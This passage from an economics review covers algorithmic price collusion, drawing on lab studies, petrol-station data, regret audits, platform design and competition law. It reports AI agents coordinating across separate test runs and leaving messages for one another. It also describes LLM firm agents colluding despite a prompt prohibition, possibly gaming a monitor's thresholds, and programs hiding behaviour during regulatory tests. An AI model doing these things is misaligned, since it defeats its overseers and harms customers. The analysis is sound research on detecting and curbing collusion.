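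Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learners in 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the learning settings from the original Calvano experiment, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. In one version with a 75% chance of another round, people cooperated in about 60% of their choices and the algorithms in fewer than 1%. When the algorithms explored far more during training, they cooperated more than people by 2 to 4 percentage points in the two versions where the chance of another round was 95% and the reward for cooperation was high.

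This helps explain Werner's finding that two algorithms outdo two people. Cooperation is easy in the two-firm market, where the required confidence is about 2%. The selected learning settings also made exploration fade about 400 times more slowly than in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. Both conditions favour algorithms in Kasberger and colleagues' data. So the comparison between people and Q-learners depends heavily on the game and on how long the algorithms have explored, and a firm could hardly let its algorithm explore that much with real customers.

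Managers may also choose not to leave pricing to the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants could either hand over pricing to a collusive algorithm for a whole supergame or receive its recommendations, which they could override. They delegated more when they could override the algorithm. In both cases, prices were lower than when people set prices without an algorithm.

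### Petrol stations in Germany and Perth

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but the public data don't show which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from the prices. A program can change prices more often and react to rivals faster than a person, so a station that adopts one should show an abrupt and lasting change in its pricing pattern. They tested each station for such structural breaks, and most of those they found came around the time the software spread.

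Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its individual stations. A station might adopt software when it already expects its margins to change, which could bias a simple comparison of adopters with other stations. Headquarters decides for many towns at once, so its decision is less likely to reflect conditions in any one of them. The method still assumes that headquarters didn't make other changes at the same time that affected margins.

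Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both adopted algorithmic pricing but not if only one did. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and says it took a couple of years to develop. The pump price rises by a much smaller percentage than the margin. For example, if a station earns 9 cents on a litre that sells for 1.50 euros, a one-third increase in its margin adds 3 cents, or 2%, to the price.

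The delay seems to reflect learning, but of a different kind from that in most simulations. German stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so two years covers roughly 17,500 periods, far fewer than Q-learning or even Frick's faster algorithm needed. The stations' software may also have worked differently. Werner notes that the neural-network programs reported in the petrol market learn from existing data sets instead of by trying out prices.

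People can take just as long to coordinate. Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied petrol retailers in Perth, Australia, where people set the prices and every retailer could see its rivals' prices. The transition to higher margins took about three years. Large retailers led it by raising prices and experimenting with simple, regular patterns that others could recognise and follow. Normann and Sternberg quote the study's explanation that simple price structures are "easy to experiment with and communicate to rivals". A gradual rise in margins over several years therefore does not distinguish learning algorithms from people.

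### Simple rules and fast reactions online

Many sellers use software that doesn't learn. Werner cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) of companies that provide pricing tools to sellers on platforms such as Amazon. Of these tools, 27% were advertised as self-learning, while 44% of the providers used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

Fixed rules can also keep prices high. Musolff (2021) studied the pricing decisions of independent sellers on Amazon and concluded that simple algorithms can facilitate tacit collusion "by reducing the set of available strategies" (quoted in Normann and Sternberg). In the logit market, for example, suppose one of two firms installs a program that immediately matches its rival's price. The rival can no longer win customers by undercutting, and it can safely charge a high price because the matching firm can no longer undercut either. The rival's most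 profitable price is then 1.925, the monopoly price.

A simple pricing rule can train a self-learning algorithm to charge high prices. Normann and Sternberg cite simulations by Kastius and Schlosser (2021) in which a simple program charged a competitive price until its self-learning rival began to charge a high one.

Fast pricing software can raise prices without collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that all sellers' prices rise when some sellers can change prices faster than others. In the logit market, for example, a slow firm might set its price once a week, and a fast firm would then respond with its own best price. The slow firm knows that if it cuts its price, the fast firm will follow before many customers have switched.

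| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm when both set prices at the same time** | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| **Slow firm** | 1.638 | 0.237 |
| **Fast firm** | 1.545 | 0.294 |

Both firms earn more than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the fast one gains more because it undercuts the slow one. Neither threatens the other or forgoes profit, but customers still pay more.

### What field data cannot separate

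The German results rule out some simple explanations. If the software had merely helped stations judge what drivers were willing to pay, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. Speed also seems an incomplete explanation. Brown and MacKay predict higher prices when only one of two firms has fast software, but Assad and colleagues found no significant change in that case. This is not decisive, because the other station's manager might not have noticed that the rival had automated its prices, and so might not have accounted for its faster reactions.

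Learned collusion is harder to distinguish from matching rules. If two gas stations each installed a program that matched the other's price increases, their margins could rise gradually as managers adjusted the settings. From outside, the programs would look like two learners that had slowly discovered a high price. Researchers can't settle the question using the tests they run on trained agents, because the code of commercial pricing software is usually secret.

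Shared vendors could produce the same pattern. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the German study, discuss this possibility in a later summary in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Competitors can collude through a vendor that supplies them all, an arrangement called hub-and-spoke collusion. Even without such a scheme, stations that bought the same program could end up with coordinated prices, regardless of what the programs later learned about each other.

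Rising costs are another possible explanation. Margins already account for the wholesale price of petrol, but not for wages, rents or the cost of the software. To explain the German pattern, these costs would have to rise mainly where both competitors adopted the software, and not at stations without competitors, which is possible but unlikely. Rising costs are harder to rule out in online markets, where researchers often don't know what each seller paid for its stock.

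The field evidence therefore supports the claim that margins rose when competing stations both adopted pricing software, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the programs learned to collude.

### Coordination across separate test runs

In 2026, AI agents also coordinated when their developers meant them to work independently. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two cases that came to light in August, one involving OpenAI's agents and the other Anthropic's Mythos 5 in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Agents in separate runs found one another through shared systems and acted together against outside targets. Some of OpenAI's agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Following others' visible behaviour can be tacit coordination, but OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another, which is explicit communication.

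## Audits, platform rules and competition law

Investigators of an ordinary cartel look for emails, phone calls and meetings. Independent learners leave none of these, but their software can record every price and sale. A regulator could use those records to check whether each seller's prices were consistent with competition, without showing that the sellers communicated.

### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing a seller's swap regret, the extra profit it would have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. For a seller with cost c over T rounds, this is

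R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p in that round if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, and the maximum is taken over all such rules. A seller passes if its regret is close enough to zero.

Suppose both firms in the logit market charge the monopoly price of 1.925 in half of the rounds and the Nash price of 1.473 in the other half. Replacing 1.925 with 1.66 would raise a firm's profit by 0.074 in each of those rounds, while no replacement for 1.473 would help. The firm's regret, averaged over all rounds, is therefore 0.037. The calculation leaves out later retaliation, so a high price fails the audit even if the threat of a price war makes it the most profitable price in the long run.

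Comparing the seller's profit with that of the best single price would be a weaker test. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. One seller can recognise customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, because it could no longer charge the low-value customers less than the others. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which the audit detects. The audit also allows sellers to respond to the same information. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays if that is each hotel's best response to demand.

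The records show sales only at the price the seller charged, so the auditor has to estimate sales at the other prices. Suppose a program charges 1.66 in a random 2% of rounds and sells 0.624 units each time. The auditor divides 0.624 by 0.02, then counts the resulting 31.2 units in each of those rounds and zero in all others. The average over all rounds is then 0.624, the correct figure. This method requires the program to try every price occasionally. With 15 prices and a minimum probability of 1% for each, a firm might have to choose its price at random 15% of the time.

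*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price the program never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, usually those at the nearest lower price it does try. This puts the burden of proof on the seller. A firm that never varied its price would fail the audit whether or not it was colluding.

The audit may also need a lot of data. The formula in the 2024 proposal implies that detecting a regret of 0.074 with 95% confidence in the 15-price logit market could take about 120 billion rounds if the program tries each price at least 1% of the time. This is a worst-case guarantee, and much less data may often be enough. Still, Hartline and colleagues consider the method most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

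### When the auditor does not know the costs

A high price can be competitive if costs are high, and a regulator rarely knows a seller's costs exactly. A seller therefore passes the audit if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost. In the logit market, the monopoly price of 1.925 would be a firm's best response to the same price from its rival if each unit cost about 1.53 to make. The true cost is 1, but an auditor who thought 1.53 was plausible would have to pass both firms if they charged the monopoly price.

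The 2025 study found the same problem in simulations of two Q-learners without memory. Their costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and they usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor accepted costs as high as 0.3, even if the seller had not lied about its costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in a given market, and that software vendors could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

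### Looking for retaliation instead

A regulator could instead force a price cut and see whether the rival's program retaliates, as researchers do with trained agents. This requires access to the program and a realistic market to test it in. According to the 2024 proposal, a regulator can try only a few of the situations a program might face, and a program could hide its behaviour during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

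Testing for retaliation also misses high prices that do not depend on it. The memoryless Q-learners in the cost example could not retaliate, so they would pass such a test. Arslan and colleagues' agents that could not see their rivals' prices would also pass, although a check for profitable price changes flagged most of their high prices.

The regret audit has the opposite flaw: it fails some sellers that are not colluding. In the earlier example of a slow firm and a fast one, the slow firm charges 1.638 because it expects its rival to follow any price cut. If the auditor treats the rival's price of 1.545 as fixed, the slow firm's best price is about 1.50 and its regret is 0.016. A firm can also fail just by pricing badly. Hartline accepts that it is debatable whether price leadership like the slow firm's is collusion, and proposes requiring competitive behaviour instead, which is easier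 to define than collusion. Any seller can meet that standard, whatever its rivals do, by using a no-swap-regret algorithm.

### Feedback on actions not taken

Regulators and platforms can also try to stop high prices from emerging, for example by telling each seller's program what the seller would have earned at other prices. In theory this prevents spontaneous coupling, and it made prices competitive in some simulations, though profits stayed above the Nash level in Arslan and colleagues' experiment. A platform that sees every seller's sales is well placed to estimate these earnings.

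But giving sellers more information can hurt customers. Hickok (2024) studied platforms that use their private information about demand to recommend prices. In simulations with pricing algorithms, the recommendations reduced average consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, by 31%. Hickok also proved that when firms compete or collude in the usual way, the platform's optimal recommendations reveal all its information about demand, and no other design is worse for customers. Feedback that corrects a program's mistaken estimates may therefore also reveal how much more customers would pay.

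### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

Platforms also decide which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) analyses a rule that shows customers only a fixed number of the cheapest products. If the firms compete, they cut prices to cost so that their products are shown. Customers lose some variety, but in theory they still gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. If the firms collude and keep colluding under the rule, customers are worse off. The table applies the rule to the two-firm logit market.

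| | Platform shows both firms | Platform shows only the cheaper firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Price if the firms compete** | 1.473 | 1.00 |
| **Consumer surplus if they compete** | 0.715 | 1.005 |
| **Price if the firms collude** | 1.925 | 1.80 |
| **Consumer surplus if they collude** | 0.327 | 0.291 |

The rule makes collusion somewhat harder. Under it, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain the monopoly price, up from 0.39, because a firm that undercuts its rival gets all the customers. But software that changes prices daily easily meets that threshold.

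A second rule makes it hard for rivals to punish a firm that cuts its price. The platform keeps favouring that firm in later periods unless it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.10, for example, a firm that cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.70 and holds it there keeps its advantage until a rival charges less than 1.60. Johnson and colleagues show that this rule can make collusion unsustainable even for firms that are almost infinitely patient.

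They also tested both rules on Q-learners. The simple rule lowered prices and sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 35%, but it did not always help customers, especially when the learners were patient. The second rule lowered prices much further and sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that such rules stop the algorithms from taking turns to serve customers and splitting the profits.

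Steering of this kind is practical because platforms already do something similar. Amazon's Buy Box features one seller of a product and makes the others harder to find. According to *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (2025), a place in the box strongly affects sales, and sellers' software changes prices partly to win it. A platform may profit from lower prices, depending on how it earns money. But if it takes a share of revenue, it may prefer high prices, and a regulator would then have to require the steering rule.

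### Changing partners and hiding prices

A platform that assigns trading partners can keep changing them, which lowered prices in Arslan and colleagues' experiment. This isn't possible where location determines who competes, as with petrol stations.

Hiding rivals' prices has a less reliable effect, and it brought Q-learners close to competitive profits only when their partners also changed. It is also difficult in practice, because a seller can usually look up rivals' prices on the same website its customers use. Hiding prices also conflicts with giving feedback on actions not taken. For example, an auction platform that tells losing bidders what bid would have won reveals a rival's bid.

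### Rules for language-model agents

Language models can read instructions, so a firm might tell them not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with outside enforcement. In the experiment, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. They could divide the market by each specialising in one good, which the researchers treated as a sign of collusion. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each paired with themselves and with the other two.

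One group of agents faced no rule, and a second had a prompt that prohibited collusion and market division. A third group faced an automated monitor that tracked quantities and market shares and reported both firms' status to them every round. After a warning, the monitor could fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and then suspend it from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower penalties by returning to more competitive behaviour. The table shows results for 90 runs per group.

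| | No rule | Prohibition in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion either.

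The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so it did not work mainly by deterring the agents in advance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the regular notices, which included advice on how to return to good standing.

A bigger concern is that the monitor penalised specialisation and market concentration, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used to measure collusion. The agents may have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting output in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that fall came from the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

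### When coordination is wanted

Designers of a robot team or a shared fishery would reverse many of these measures. They would let agents see what the others are doing, since Grupen and colleagues' pursuers caught faster prey when they could see each other. They would keep partners together, unless the agents will later have to work with strangers. They would give feedback on actions not taken only if the agents' rewards overlap enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Rewarding the first agent to defect lowers prices in a market, but it would reward overfishing in a fishery, where a monitor should instead fine agents that take too much.

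### Why competition law looks for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. As Dorner explains, courts read these words as requiring an agreement, so they usually want evidence that the firms communicated. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel prices if there is additional evidence that the firms did not act independently.

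The reason is partly practical. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that parallel pricing was undesirable but it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. It is much harder for a court to order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react than to order firms to stop meeting.

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. A concerted practice need not amount to an agreement, but it does require firms to knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. A firm that watches its rivals' prices and adapts to them independently does not break this rule. In both systems, firms whose programs separately learned to charge high prices may therefore have done nothing illegal.

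### When competitors share a vendor

The legal position is different if competitors send confidential data to the same software company. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share sensitive information and align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement under which the software would stop using competitors' current confidential data to set rents. The case did not depend on whether any algorithm had learned to collude, because the landlords allegedly shared information through RealPage.

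California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting such an algorithm's recommended prices. New York's law targets software that coordinates residential rents. California's definition of a shared algorithm does not include programs that two firms train separately, so its law does not cover collusion that those programs learn independently.

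Hartline and colleagues (2026) criticise both laws for trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. In some games, learners with no swap regret cannot avoid useful correlation, so a strict requirement of independence could ban competitive algorithms too. However, the proof uses specially constructed games, and the requirement might do less harm in ordinary price competition, where many learners reach a Nash equilibrium. The argument is also weak against a ban on pooling confidential data, because a program can learn to compete without its rivals' private records.

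### Should the law prohibit the outcome?

The main argument for prohibiting collusive prices, however they arise, is that customers pay the same with or without an agreement. Software also weakens Breyer's objection, because the regret audit in effect requires a firm to set its prices without counting on its rivals' reactions, and a firm can choose an algorithm that does so. Ordering a firm to remove the program's memory would be simpler but not enough, because learners without memory can also keep prices high.

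The main argument against judging pricing algorithms by the prices they set is that regulators would have to decide which prices are too high. If they overestimate firms' costs, they could miss collusion, and if they underestimate them, they could penalize firms that are competing. Firms might also give up software that cuts their costs or helps them respond faster to changes in supply. Dorner concluded in 2021 that it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, but that shared pricing software might already justify new legislation.

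Lawmakers could also ban particular kinds of program instead of particular prices, as the legal economist Joseph Harrington has proposed. With a clear ban, known as a per se rule, firms would know in advance what they may use. Where a program's effect depends on the market, a court could weigh its harms and benefits case by case, which US law calls the rule of reason. Hartline and colleagues would combine the two approaches by requiring every seller to pass the audit and having regulators investigate when the plausible range of a seller's costs is too wide for the audit result to mean much. This seems workable for a large online platform that already records every sale, but much less so for petrol stations, which cannot easily charge random prices to prove that they are competing.
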